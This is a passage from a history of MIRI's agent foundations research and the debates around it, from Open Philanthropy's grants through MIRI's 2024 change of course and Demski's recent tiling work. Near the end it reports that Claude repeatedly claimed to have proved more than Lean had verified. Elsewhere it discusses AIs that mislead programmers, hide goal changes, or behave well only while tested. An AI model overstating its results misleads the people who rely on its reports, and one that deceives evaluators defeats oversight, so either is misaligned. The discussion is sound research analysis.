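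Open Philanthropy gave MIRI more money a year later. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) describes a grant of $3.75 million over three years, intended to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The main reason was a "very positive review" of logical induction by a machine learning researcher whom the field regarded as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of comparable standing and with an interest in AI safety who was so excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made more AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement. Its advisers' arguments, taken together, still left it sceptical, but it was now more confident that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable, the usual justification for contingency research.

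### Tens of changes instead of billions

One of the advisers who doubted the Löbian obstacle cited an argument by Christiano in Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*. Christiano imagined an AI that shares its makers' values and can estimate any quantity as well as they can. Such an AI would estimate the value of building a successor without predictably guessing too high or too low, so it would give the successor the right weight in its decision. Christiano concluded that researchers would probably solve the problem of stable self-improvement on the way to human-level AI, or could safely leave it to a human-level AI.

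Christiano also disputed the idea that an AI might make billions of risky changes. If each change makes an AI 30% better at designing AI, ten changes make it 1.3¹⁰, or almost 14, times as productive, and the work that went into the original design is obsolete. People should therefore worry about tens of changes. If the improvements come in smaller pieces, the AI can save them up and test them as a batch. While it waits, it works at no less than 1/1.3, or 77%, of the speed it could have had. The older version can also watch the newer one at work before handing over.

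With so few changes, small risks have little chance to add up. A batch of a thousand small edits might carry more risk than a single edit, but Christiano expected the failures of related edits to be highly correlated. He also thought that a dangerous bug, unlike most bugs, would have to leave the program working almost exactly as intended while changing its goal and giving it a reason to hide the change.

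The argument assumes an AI that already has the right values, so it does not help anyone build the first version. But for a limited system that people redesign a few times under supervision, the argument removes most of the reason to develop a theory of tiling agents first.

### Dewey's estimate of 10%

Dewey explained Open Philanthropy's scepticism more fully in 2017. Its staff had by then spent over 100 hours trying to write down detailed versions of MIRI's case. They found these unpersuasive and thought they did not capture MIRI's views very well, so Dewey fell back on a simpler version:

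1. Advanced AI will have a huge effect on the world, and in many plausible cases people will be unable to intervene once it is capable enough.
2. Designers who have no satisfying description of how an AI should reason and make decisions will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes are likely to make the AI catastrophically misaligned.
4. Designers without such a description are therefore likely to cause a catastrophe.

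This version treats MIRI's work as basic science, which protects people from problems they have not thought of. It does not link specific theoretical problems to specific accidents. Dewey accepted that basic science has an excellent record, citing James Clerk Maxwell and Alan Turing among others, and agreed that existing theories such as causal decision theory were unsatisfying.

Dewey doubted that MIRI's research would produce a description that designers could use. MIRI seemed to be aiming for sets of axioms that completely describe some part of good reasoning, and Dewey knew of no case in which such axioms had helped anyone design a real AI system or find and fix a fault in one. The closest existing work was Solomonoff induction and AIXI, an ideal agent that uses it to plan. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told Dewey that AIXI inspired their work, but MIRI was claiming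 much more than inspiration. In theory, a neural network that predicts its next input may be describable as an approximation to Solomonoff induction, but that description might not help anyone work out how the network could fail.

Dewey acknowledged that people might not have tried hard enough to apply such descriptions, and said that serious attempts to do so were most likely to change his view.

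Another reason for doubt was that few AI researchers advocated the work. MIRI's distance from universities and its unusual style could explain some of this, but other researchers had taken up MIRI's ideas on corrigibility and on specifying human values. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI professor, had made aligning AI with human values a central theme. Still, a lack of advocates does not prove that an idea is poor. MIRI's decision theory seemed to Dewey a very significant step forward for philosophy, though few professional philosophers supported it.

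Dewey gave about a 20% chance that MIRI's theory would significantly help people build aligned AI by the time any advanced AI was possible, assuming the theory matured and researchers did little other work on alignment. He lowered this to about 10% to account for other alignment research. These are not estimates of the chance that the theory was required, because a theory can help significantly without being necessary.

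Even so, Dewey wanted somebody to continue the research. Few others would fund it if MIRI's supporters did not, and Dewey thought there was more than a 1% chance that MIRI's thoughtful and experienced staff were closer to the truth.

### Training an AI to seek approval

Dewey lowered his estimate from 20% to 10% because he thought an alternative had perhaps a 75% chance of being more promising. Researchers could train an AI to reason in ways that match people's demonstrations or win their approval. Such an AI would reach a very harmful decision only through a long series of steps that people endorsed. It would also learn people's sanity checks and rules of thumb, including those they use when unsure which decision theory is correct. Dewey wanted the AI to recognise unfamiliar situations and consult people more often in them.

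Dewey relied heavily on Christiano, who described an AI called Arthur and its human overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. It does not look for the action that best achieves some goal in the world. In chess, for example, Arthur would not play a brilliant move if it expected Hugh to think the move was bad.

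Hugh has to choose ratings carefully. Suppose Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse, but expects Hugh to know whether it is safe. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, Arthur expects a rating of 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for a detour, so it crosses. If Hugh instead rates an unnecessary detour 0.999, because it wastes only a little time, Arthur expects slightly more than 0.999 for the detour and takes it.

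This design would change what builders need to know in advance. Christiano worried that an AI with a fixed goal might never correct a bad decision theory or bad starting assumptions, but Arthur could replace its way of making decisions if Hugh approved. Arthur's reflective stability also depends on Hugh, who can disapprove of any change that would stop Arthur from seeking approval. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur would probably do lazy work, which people would notice, whereas an AI with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake.

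Christiano argued that small errors would tend to shrink, because even an AI that only roughly understands what people want can work out that they would rather it asked them than killed them. Dewey quoted his image of a correct answer surrounded by a huge crater of good enough ones that all lead to the same place. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* disputes a related argument of Christiano's and describes the process that argument refers to as ordinary engineering, in which people test a design, work out what went wrong and fix it. If so, a limited system's errors would tend to shrink during development, when its builders can repeat the cycle, but not during the pivotal act.

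Hugh's understanding also limits what Arthur can do. If only Arthur can tell whether a nanomachine is safe, Hugh's approval is weak evidence that it is. To address this, Christiano proposed starting with a weak AI and a human overseer and strengthening both together, so that the overseer always stays slightly more capable than the AI. In practice, a person uses existing AI assistants to judge the next, more capable one. *Iterated Amplification* (Christiano, 2018) collects a series of essays on this approach.

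Christiano did not claim to have solved the problem of hidden reasoning. Arthur might use a goal-directed process internally to predict Hugh's ratings. Christiano hoped Arthur's internal decisions could be approval-directed too, but at first thought this unlikely to work if designers found the AI by searching blindly for whatever performed well. He later decided it probably could, even for a system trained almost entirely by gradient descent, the standard way to adjust a neural network. His main priority became handling that case or finding out exactly what prevented it. This problem of hidden reasoning is close to the fourth step of Taylor's argument, about the goals of reasoning that designers cannot see.

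Yudkowsky was much less hopeful. He expected an AI trained to copy people's thinking to differ from them in strange ways, and thought that removing the differences would take more than six months of chaotic work. Christiano expected it to take less. Yudkowsky cited generative adversarial networks, pairs of neural networks that learn to produce realistic images by competing with each other. He thought these would have worked almost the first time anyone tried them if Christiano were right. The six-month threshold matters for a pivotal act because a leading project might have only that long before others catch up.

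Dewey acknowledged that very little work had been done on the alternative, and that aligning an AI far more powerful than people might be much harder if it had learned its rules of reasoning from examples. Dewey also thought it possible, though unlikely, that parts of MIRI's agenda would "turn out to be necessary for reliability", and considered this the main way in which an AI that learned to reason from people might still need MIRI's theory. Dewey's two examples were logical uncertainty and a "benign universal prior", a version of Solomonoff induction that intelligent planners inside its hypotheses could not take over.

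### Soares's reply

Soares called Dewey's four steps a decent summary but wanted to change the third. He claimed that designers can make many apparently small mistakes early on that leave a system extremely hard to align later, though he did not think every minor mistake led to catastrophe.

He compared these to a decision about the programming language C in the early 1970s. A program needs a way to find where a piece of text in memory ends. The designers of C marked the end with a zero instead of storing the length at the beginning. A program that copies text until it reaches the zero can run past the space set aside for the copy and overwrite whatever comes next, and attackers can use this to take control of the computer. The choice saved a little memory, but it was still a major source of security holes decades later because so much software depended on it.

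Soares did not think AGI software had to be bug-free or proven safe before anyone ran it. He thought a system with a serious design flaw would most likely not work, or might be so obviously misaligned that its developers would know not to use it. He told Dewey that a careful team would most likely fail because it could not build AGI, or because it could see that its AGI was misaligned and "can't figure out how to achieve alignment in any reasonable amount of time".

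On this account, theory is valuable partly because it saves time. A team that has to carry out a pivotal act within months would not have time to notice an early mistake and start again, as a team with twenty years would, and another group's AI might cause the catastrophe while it tried. The builders of a limited system could therefore need the theory to meet their deadline, even if they could manage without it given enough time.

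Soares also wanted less emphasis on unforeseen problems, because MIRI often focused on kinds of failure it considered easy to foresee. But when he gave logical uncertainty as an example, he said MIRI did not have in mind "a concrete failure" that would probably occur if developers did not understand it. He expected that understanding how a system handled logical uncertainty would help people ensure that its internal processes worked towards their goals. He thought a way of directing a system's thinking would be particularly hard to improvise late in development.

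He agreed with Dewey that AIXI had little influence, but thought this was because it combined ideas that researchers were already using. He considered Shannon's and Turing's work and Bayesian probability better examples of useful theory. Bayesian probability helps machine learning researchers explain why a method should work, and he thought a good account of logical uncertainty could be useful in the same way.

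Dewey was confused about why, if MIRI concentrated on foreseeable failures, its main example was a topic it had chosen without any particular failure in mind. Dewey asked for one or two examples of failures that a topic on the agenda would address.

Soares listed three kinds of failure that MIRI expected. An AI might push its solutions to extremes. Its objective might match the intended one while it was weak but diverge as it became more capable. Or it might have an incentive to mislead its programmers. He did not pair any of these with a theoretical problem, saying that there was usually no simple relationship between the two and that MIRI expected the theory to help "in a gestalt way" with many failures at once. For instance, a basic understanding of how to reason about actions one does not take would help people understand the first AGI systems in general, and so deal better with deception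 or unstable goals. Dewey promised to think more about this.

The answer makes MIRI's position consistent but hard to test. Restricting an AI to one task does not remove the need for a general understanding of its reasoning, so Soares's argument still applies to a limited system. But because the argument rests on this general need, nobody can identify a specific accident that would happen if the system's designers did not know about logical induction.

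### Deconfusion

In 2018, MIRI began describing its research aim as "deconfusion", or making a subject clear enough to think about without contradiction or muddle. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, explain the idea with examples from the history of science. People were once confused about infinity, electromagnetism and the origin of animals, and later found ways to reason about them coherently. MIRI's staff hoped to do the same for agents, imagined actions and logical uncertainty by working on the confusion directly.

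Yudkowsky compared building an aligned AI without this understanding to building a Moon rocket before anyone had invented calculus or Newtonian physics. Newton imagined a cannon on a mountain that fires a ball so fast that it falls around the Earth forever. No engineer would build the cannon, but someone who does not understand why the ball would orbit is not ready to aim a rocket at the Moon. MIRI worked on similarly artificial problems, such as an agent that cannot choose between $5 and $10, for the same reason.

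Deconfusion is a more modest aim than the one Dewey had criticised. It requires only that people end up much less confused, not that they have a complete set of axioms or even a finished theory. This fits Yudkowsky's earlier prediction that only the simple core of each result would carry over to real systems, and resembles Bensinger's explanation of why MIRI studied decision theory.

The change also makes the requirement vaguer, because it is much easier to tell whether a theorem has been proved than how confused a team can be and still build a task AGI safely.

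### Whether intelligence is more like momentum or fitness

Ngo thought that the enthusiasm for this research came from a broader attitude, which he named "realism about rationality" in September 2018. *Something like realism about rationality*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, quotes his description of it as a mindset in which reasoning and intelligence are "more like momentum than like fitness". An object's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and physicists can use this formula to make exact predictions. Biologists also need the concept of fitness, but an animal's fitness depends on too many details of its body and surroundings for a short formula to cover. If intelligence is like fitness, a search for its exact laws may produce little that applies to a real AI.

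By 2020, Ngo preferred to frame the disagreement differently, as being about how much people can learn from the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence about the AGIs they are worried about. Framed this way, the objection applies especially strongly to a minimal system, because its builders try to keep it as far from that limit as the task allows.

Demski replied that the attitude Ngo described did not motivate his work, and that rejecting it would hardly change his view of MIRI's research. Rice and Manheim quote him as saying in 2018, "I don't think there's a true rationality out there in the world". He worked on agent foundations because he was still confused after accepting this, and because AI safety seemed fairly hopeless to him while people were so confused about the things they call intelligence and agency.

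Defenders of the research could also answer that the study of logical uncertainty is about agents with limited computing power, so it was never only about the limiting case. Logical induction's standard for a reasoner includes how it improves along the way. But its guarantees apply only in the long run, so this answers Ngo's point partly at best. Ngo later wrote that he basically endorsed something very close to the view he had criticised.

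Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, made a related objection. He expected MIRI's theories to remain too imprecise to support conclusions "2+ levels above" them. Exact theories can support long chains of reasoning. For example, engineers can use physics to design a chip, and programmers can rely on the chip without thinking about the physics. A loose theory may be useful for what it directly describes, but its errors grow as people build further conclusions on it. To apply a theory of ideal reasoning to a neural network, people would have to get from the ideal reasoner to the training method, and then to what the trained network does in a new situation. Shah thought an imprecise theory might improve people's understanding of reasoning but would probably not yield important conclusions about the systems they were building.

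Shah also thought that people could align early powerful systems directly and then use them to help with the theory. MIRI's plan likewise began with a limited system and left the full alignment problem until later. If Shah was right, the limited system does not need the theory, which can wait until the later stage.

The difficulty is choosing the limited system's first job. Yudkowsky considered alignment research a more dangerous task for an AI than nanotechnology, and Soares and Fallenstein had warned that people without a theory may not know what to ask for. Christiano partly answered the second worry in his essay on self-improvement, where he argued that an AI that wants to make accurate predictions will tend to adopt any pattern of reasoning that helps it do so, even one its designers left out. This could give the AI good methods of reasoning, but people would still have to judge whether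 its alignment proposals were sound.

### Four cases for the research

Rice and Manheim thought these debates kept repeating partly because people were defending and attacking different claims. They distinguished four arguments for MIRI's research. Everyone who makes one of the last three also claims that aligning AI smarter than humans is impossible without the research.

| Case | What the research would provide | What follows for a limited system |
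|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some useful knowledge about safety | The theory may help, but nobody needs it |
| Deconfusion | Clearer concepts, with or without an exact theory | The designers need the concepts |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build an aligned AI from the ground up | The designers need the theory, and the AI embodies it |
| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict roughly what any AI will do | The designers need the theory to judge an AI they built by other means |

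Wei Dai argued from *incidental utility*, saying that decision theory can help people understand how an AI with a flawed decision procedure might fail. This argument is easy to defend, but it gives the builders of a task AGI no reason to wait for the theory. Dai also said the work might speed up AI more than it helped with alignment, which was part of why he stopped doing research on decision theory.

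MIRI's staff most often defended their research as *deconfusion*, a way to become less confused about the concepts involved. This argument applies to a limited system if the system is smarter than people in the ways that matter for its task. Critics replied that research on other topics could also reduce confusion. Ngo, for example, argued that research on machine learning safety clarifies some of the same concepts.

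Rice and Manheim distinguish the remaining two cases using a predicate P(x), where P(x) means that people can understand and predict an AI system x well enough to be satisfied with it. Precise specification requires a theory that makes P(x) true for at least one advanced system (∃x P(x)), while prediction requires a theory that makes it true for all of them (∀x P(x)).

*Precise specification* suits the plan for a minimal aligned AGI well, because that plan needs only one machine and its builders can choose the design. It is the only one of the four cases that would put the theory into the machine itself. Demski expected that people would eventually be able to build agents from the ground up, though he did not necessarily claim to be working towards this. Christiano thought that good reasoning was probably too messy for an exact theory. Dewey's doubts apply even if such a theory exists, since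 using it might take too much computation.

Timing also matters, because a project that has to act ahead of its competitors can build from the theory only if the theory is ready in time. This is why MIRI's 2017 plan depended on steering the field towards kinds of AI that people can understand.

If the field develops independently, builders have to work with whatever systems machine learning produces, and the relevant argument is the one from *prediction*. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who made this argument, though critics such as Dewey sometimes seemed to attribute it to MIRI. John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, did make it, comparing the theory he wanted to statistical mechanics, which explains heat and pressure through the average behaviour of huge numbers of particles. Physicists could in principle calculate everything from quantum mechanics instead, but in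 practice they could predict little of interest that way.

A limited system does not need a theory this general. Its operators have to predict one machine during one task, and their methods need not work on any other AI. They could study that machine's internal workings, test it on parts of the job and restrict what it can do. Whether this would be enough is a question about machine learning safety. In Rice and Manheim's summary of the argument, MIRI's research is a top priority only if work on machine learning safety is unlikely to succeed, even if a theory of rationality would help align AGI.

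## 2020–2026: Powerful AI arrives without the theory

In 2017, MIRI moved its main effort from agent foundations to a largely confidential engineering research programme. In its strategic background that year, MIRI called for an AGI whose reasoning developers could explain. It doubted that training large neural networks in the usual way would produce one, and it used the new programme to look for another way to build powerful AI.

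### MIRI changes course

In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the search for practical foundations for AI that did not depend on gradient descent had "largely failed". This was the part of the programme that had excited him most, but neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Soares did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory behind the project, but he thought the work was going too slowly given how soon AGI might arrive.

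Bensinger explained that MIRI was cutting back the programme it had begun in 2017 and still supported work on agent foundations, so the decision was not a judgment against logical induction or decision theory. In a later discussion he added that MIRI as a whole had diversified away from the agent foundations agenda years before. Garrabrant estimated that over about a decade MIRI had employed an average of four agent foundations researchers whose progress outsiders could follow. With so few researchers, slow progress is weak evidence that the problems have no solution.

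A theory of good reasoning would have been most useful to people designing a new kind of AI that they could understand from the start. After MIRI gave up its own attempt to design one, anyone who wanted a limited AI soon would almost certainly have to build it from neural networks. They could use the theory only to help judge a machine whose inner workings nobody had designed.

When a reader asked about MIRI's plan for solving alignment, Bensinger answered that MIRI did not have one. It would help fund any idea that seemed to have even a little hope, and would put everything into an idea that had a lot, but it knew of no idea that hopeful. He still advised the companies building the most powerful AI to aim for a pivotal act, and to choose the one that would be easiest to align an AI to perform.

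In 2023, MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities. Its 2024 mission and strategy update gave two main reasons. OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some staff more than they expected, and made it seem more plausible that people could build a world-destroying AGI with few or no further advances in algorithms. Politicians and the public had also taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. MIRI now wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. If governments would not agree to that yet, it wanted them to prepare the legal and technical means to stop later.

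Until shortly before then, MIRI had placed much more hope in "some AI-alignment-mediated solution to AGI proliferation", which describes a pivotal act performed by a task AGI. A treaty would end the acute risk period without such an AGI. MIRI thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of. By then Yudkowsky and Soares believed people should not attempt technical alignment until they had found ways to make themselves more intelligent.

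The remaining agent foundations researchers left MIRI in June 2024. MIRI (2024) explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in time. Demski, one of the researchers, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" the team.

These reasons concern time and are compatible with the view that a safe task AGI needs the theory. If it does, and nobody can finish the theory soon enough, people should give up on the task AGI too, which is roughly what MIRI did. Some people thought MIRI gave up too early. One commenter on the 2024 update estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions. The commenter argued that progress on alignment could come as suddenly as it did in physics, where researchers spent decades looking for the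 ether, a substance they thought carried light, before Einstein showed that they did not need it.

### Mathematics without a theory of guessing

While MIRI was changing course, neural networks became very good at mathematics. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. That was a gold-medal score. By 2026, Demski was using an AI model for original research on logical induction itself, as he described in *What comes with cheap math?*

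A search for a difficult proof cannot try every possible argument, so the models had to keep judging which unproved statements were probably true and which were worth trying to prove. This meant handling logical uncertainty, including choosing what to think about, a problem that logical induction does not cover. The networks learned to make these judgements in training, without anyone building in a theory of how to make them.

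So engineers can build a capable AI without giving it a theory of logical uncertainty. Soares said as much in 2017, when he denied claiming that developers would have to understand good reasoning to build a powerful system. He thought they would need that understanding to align one, and AI's success at mathematics is not evidence against this view.

This success supports MIRI's worry in one respect. The second step of Taylor's argument was that, by default, the important reasoning in a powerful AI would take place in parts its designers did not understand, and this has happened. Such reasoning is also unusually low-risk in mathematics, because a proof checker catches every bad guess before anyone relies on it. The operators of a task AGI would have no such checker for a plan to release nanomachines.

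### Whether a neural network is a mathematical puzzle

MIRI justified studying logical uncertainty partly by what an AI that builds its own successors would need. In *Considering the Relevance of Computational Uncertainty for AI Safety* (November 2025), Cole Wyeth, a computer science PhD student at the University of Waterloo, argued that this reason had become much weaker. ("Computational uncertainty" is another name for logical uncertainty.) Wyeth works on agent foundations and considers it essential, so this was criticism from within the field.

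Wyeth thought the old argument suited a seed AI, the self-rewriting program of Yudkowsky's early plans. It would begin as readable code that worked for reasons its programmers understood, and improve mainly by rewriting itself. It might already learn as fast as a person when it first read the internet. A language model instead starts by absorbing a vast amount of text, learns from it inefficiently, and ends up as trillions of numbers that nobody can read.

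People are technically logically uncertain about such a network, since its numbers and its input determine what it will do. Wyeth argued that in practice this is like any other scientific uncertainty, and compared it to that of a neuroscientist trying to predict someone's next words from a recording of their brain. If the recording is too detailed to analyse in time, she works from a rough summary, which leaves her in much the same position as if her instruments had been too crude to record the details. Either way she lacks some information, and she can make predictions and test them as usual.

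A neural network is even easier to experiment on, because people can run it on any input they choose. They are mainly unsure which inputs it will receive. Wyeth similarly argued that someone who had read all the training data, but could not work out what gradient descent would produce from it, would be in practically the same position as someone who had not read it.

Demski has pointed out that relying on experience in this way is a problem because intelligent agents can break otherwise reliable patterns, and often do so on purpose. The neuroscientist's subject could read her predictions and decide to say something else. Similarly, an AI that recognises when it is being tested could behave well in every test and differently afterwards, and its operators would then learn very little from a thousand more tests of the same kind. Operators also cannot run a network on inputs they have not thought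 of, and a pivotal act would probably produce some.

The possibility that an AI is deceiving its operators is a serious objection to trusting tests, but a weaker reason to study logical uncertainty. The operators could have a perfect theory of how to guess the digits of pi and still not know whether the AI was deceiving them. Methods for reading a network's internal reasoning would help them more directly.

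Wyeth was more sympathetic to two other reasons for studying the subject. People might want an AI to do what they would choose after thinking longer, which would require an account of what further thinking ought to change. They might also want to know which kinds of thinking they can safely hand over to a machine. Wyeth doubted that either problem was the main obstacle to safe AI, and thought that making an AI pursue any chosen goal was harder than choosing the goal. Wyeth also suspected that a fully general theory would be about as difficult as the major open problems of computational complexity, the study of how much work calculations require.

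Wyeth was still dissatisfied with existing methods. Wyeth compared deep learning to alchemy and wanted a chemistry, meaning enough understanding of training to use neural networks as reliable parts of a safe design. Agent foundations could then help by explaining how to put the parts together. Wyeth also warned that many of the problems MIRI predicted remained but had become harder to notice, because engineers could now build capable systems without solving them.

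### Whether an aligned engineer could align its successor

Wyeth's argument about successors begins with an AI that works as a software engineer:

1. The AI consists of trillions of numbers that it cannot easily understand or rewrite. If it wants a better AI engineer, it will probably train a new one.
2. It then has the problem that people had when they trained it, which is how to give a neural network the right goals.
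3. If people managed to align the first AI engineer more intelligent than themselves, that AI should be able to align the next one by similar means.
4. The next one can do the same for its own successor.

The AI relies on the methods that people used to align it and does not try to prove that its successor is trustworthy, so the Löbian obstacle does not arise.

Wyeth stressed that this argument depends on people first aligning one such AI themselves. It provides no method for doing that, which is nearly the whole problem for a pivotal act. A task AGI might finish its job without training a successor, so its builders could do without a theory of long chains of successors and still not know how to make the first system safe.

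Wyeth thought that even if an AI engineer one day became capable of writing a seed AI, people had little reason to work on the Löbian obstacle now. An aligned engineer would not rush into something unsafe when it could train an ordinary successor instead. If the engineer were not aligned, people would be better off if it did not know how to pass its goals on to a seed AI.

The third step is the weakest, because a method that worked once may not work on a more capable system. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) proves a related result about AI agents that modify themselves to get better at users' tasks. It describes two cases with the same starting agent, tests and first improved version. The agent can improve again in one case but never does in the other, and nothing measured at the first step distinguishes them. The theorem is about performance, but an alignment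 method's first success could also look the same whether or not the next attempt will fail.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) suggests one way this could happen. Training by feedback works only while the AI can represent the corrections it receives and apply them to new cases. An agent that controls how it learns, and which changes to itself it accepts, may become impossible to correct with a limited amount of feedback. An AI engineer that learned its own goals well from feedback could therefore build a successor on which feedback fails. The engineer would have to notice this and find a better method.

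Finding that method would take research, and the engineer would have to judge whether the research had succeeded. The engineer would be working on a system more capable than itself, whose worst faults might be ones nobody had learned to measure.

The first link was also missing when Wyeth wrote the essay. Wyeth noted that the usual methods of training and inspecting AI had not proved robust even on the models of the time, which people could still trick into ignoring their safety training.

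Wyeth's argument still succeeds against the older case for tiling theory. If an AI engineer fails to align its successor in 2027, it will probably be because it chose a poor training method or missed a fault, and a solution to the Löbian obstacle would not have helped. But the argument does not provide a general account of when anyone should trust the resulting system.

### Tiling with probabilities

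Demski has been trying to supply such an account. In *Seeking Collaborators*, he wrote that he knew of nobody else from the earlier work on tiling who was still pursuing it. He had lost interest in agents that demand proof, because results about probabilities seemed strong enough and seemed to rely on assumptions that were less suspicious. A few people still explore the proof-based approach. *Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) describes an agent that proves that proofs of safety will exist in the future, instead of proving safety directly.

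Demski thinks tiling matters even for an AI that nobody plans to let modify itself. If the AI would remove its limits given the chance, its builders are in effect fighting it and can never safely give it one. He also wants to apply the same mathematics to people. By his definition, one agent trusts another if it would not choose to change the other when it could. An AI that trusted people in this sense would leave them free to correct it, and people who trusted an AI would not wish they had built it differently.

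The theorems that Demski and colleagues published in 2025 concern updateless decision theory, in which an agent does what it would have committed itself to before it knew what situation it would be in. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, she gives the agent $100, but only if it would have paid her the $10 on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth:

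½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45

Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses money, so a causal or evidential agent refuses. Before the toss, such an agent would want to modify itself into one that pays. An updateless agent would pay without the modification, so it gains nothing from it.

Their main theorem says that an updateless agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, under certain assumptions. Suppose that it could change itself now so that it will be forced to take action b later. The argument is roughly this:

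1. Forcing itself to do b is worth the same as behaving in the same way now and then doing b freely. (This assumes that the world rewards what the agent does and not how it came to do it.)
2. Doing b later is worth no more than doing whatever would be best later.
3. The agent expects that if its later self picks the action that looks best, the result will be at least that good.
4. It knows that its later self will choose in this way.
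5. So the change is worth no more than leaving its later self free.

The agent does not have to know which action its later self will choose. The argument is therefore consistent with Vinge's Principle and does not require a proof system that can prove its own soundness.

Demski and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a lot. The third step requires the agent to know how good its later choice will be without knowing what the choice is, which they compare to knowing how strong your next chess move will be before you have found it. They also assume that each modification changes only one later choice and cannot set off further modifications. By contrast, a task AGI that writes control software for nanomachines settles thousands of later choices at once.

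The theorem also assumes that the agent coordinates its choices with one another. Suppose somebody asks the agent twice to press a red or a green button, and erases its memory of the first choice in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability q to pressing green on the other occasion, it expects $10q from green and $5(1 − q) from red. It will therefore press red whenever q is below one third, even though it could gain by rewriting itself to press green both times. The theorem assumes that this doesn't happen, so part of the agent's trust in itself comes from the assumptions.

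The agent in the theorem also has no trouble calculating. To model a more realistic agent, Demski and colleagues start from logical induction, but the early beliefs of a logical inductor can be almost anything. An updateless agent that kept to the commitments it would have made at the start might therefore keep to something absurd. Demski and colleagues want the agent to learn from further thought as it would from evidence. Suppose the coin in the example may be biased, and the agent and the predictor both watch some practice tosses. If the tosses show that the probability of heads is h, paying is worth $100(1 − h) − $10h, so the agent should pay only when h is below 10/11. Nobody has yet worked out how to treat the results of thinking in the same way, partly because it is unclear what counts as an observation when an agent has only thought for longer.

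*Tiling Without Omniscience* relaxes the third step. If the agent's estimate of how well its later self will choose is too low by at most ε, the agent will overestimate the benefit of modifying itself by at most ε. Under further conditions, the average error shrinks towards zero as the agent learns. Logical induction gives the same kind of long-run guarantee, which offers little protection on a project that happens once.

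One reader of *Seeking Collaborators* asked whether a pivotal act needed this theory. The reader suggested that it might be easier to argue an AI was safe if its method of learning were assumed never to change, however powerful the things it learned became. Demski did not rule out pivotal acts, but he was more hopeful about finding safety standards that many researchers could accept and that regulation might bring into commercial AI. He also warned that builders who do not know what algorithm a network has learned cannot rule out planners inside it with their own views about self-improvement. The reader thought that any good enough guarantee about the whole system would have to show that such planners were contained. They disagreed about hidden reasoning, and neither treated the Löbian obstacle as the barrier to a limited system.

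### Two reasoners and a research assistant

Demski's research has since moved closer to the situation inside AI companies. In a description of his current work, he says he has given decision theory a lower priority and now works with two logical inductors, one representing the progress of human science and philosophy and the other the progress of AI. He wants to know when the first should trust the second. This question concerns what people need to know, and it arises even if the AI never changes itself.

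In 2026, he and Anson Berns worked on it for about two months with Claude Opus 4.8, an AI model made by Anthropic. They adapted existing results on when one person should defer to another's judgement into an abstract test of trustworthiness, then looked at which proposed systems would pass. Claude wrote out the arguments and verified them in Lean, a program that checks proofs. In *What comes with cheap math?*, Demski wrote that he could now keep making progress in a way he could not with earlier models, though he was not sure it was faster than working alone.

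He also described the limits of the results. The model behaves like a causal agent in Newcomb's problem and does not account for self-fulfilling predictions. It covers whether people are giving the AI the right objective, but not whether the AI will adopt it. Even a finished version would therefore leave open the fourth step of Taylor's argument, about what goals an AI's hidden reasoning will have.

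Several times during the project, Demski also found a large gap between what Claude said it had proved and what Lean had verified. Lean can check that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not whether those assumptions describe real AI systems. Demski found that checking the assumptions still took slow human judgement, and that it had become easier to fool oneself with impressive mathematics. Soares and Fallenstein had worried in 2014 that people without a theory would not know whether they had asked an AI the right question. This seems a stronger argument for theoretical understanding now that AI can do much of the mathematics, but it applies much less to operators who ask an AI for a nanomachine than to those who ask it for alignment research.

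### Dai's retrospective

Wei Dai had been arguing against MIRI's plan to build a Friendly AI since 2004. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Dai argued that the plan would have been bad even if alignment had turned out to be easy, because MIRI would have built its own controversial philosophy into the AI and a small group would have gained enormous power. Most of the world, Dai argued, would not have agreed to this if asked. Dai also thought that the plan had encouraged others, including the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race.

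Dai's objection about confidence also applies to a task AGI. Some safety problems are hard to see, and a small team working fast and in secret is likely to miss them. A careful team would realise this and never switch its AI on, making its work pointless, while a team that did switch it on would be reckless. Dai gave the example of cryptographic systems with published proofs of security. The whole research community could examine the proofs and had good reasons to look for mistakes, yet some systems turned out years later to be insecure because a proof had relied on a false assumption about what an attacker could do.

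Dai thought that a task AGI would depend less on MIRI's moral philosophy, but that it would still have "philosophical dependencies like decision theory". Dai did not say which decisions in a limited task would depend on such philosophy. The more practical objection was that nobody had found a good task. For example, if an AI melted every GPU, people would start building new ones the next day.

One commenter replied that experts sometimes have good reason to believe a system is secure against particular kinds of attack, and that a team could try to solve alignment, check its answer many times and build nothing if it failed. Another pointed out that MIRI's supporters had always considered the plan terrible, and had defended it because they thought every alternative was worse. Dai's alternative was to delay AI and use the time to raise human intelligence, for example by selecting embryos. The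 commenter doubted that this would help, since a world with more geniuses would probably also develop dangerous AI faster.

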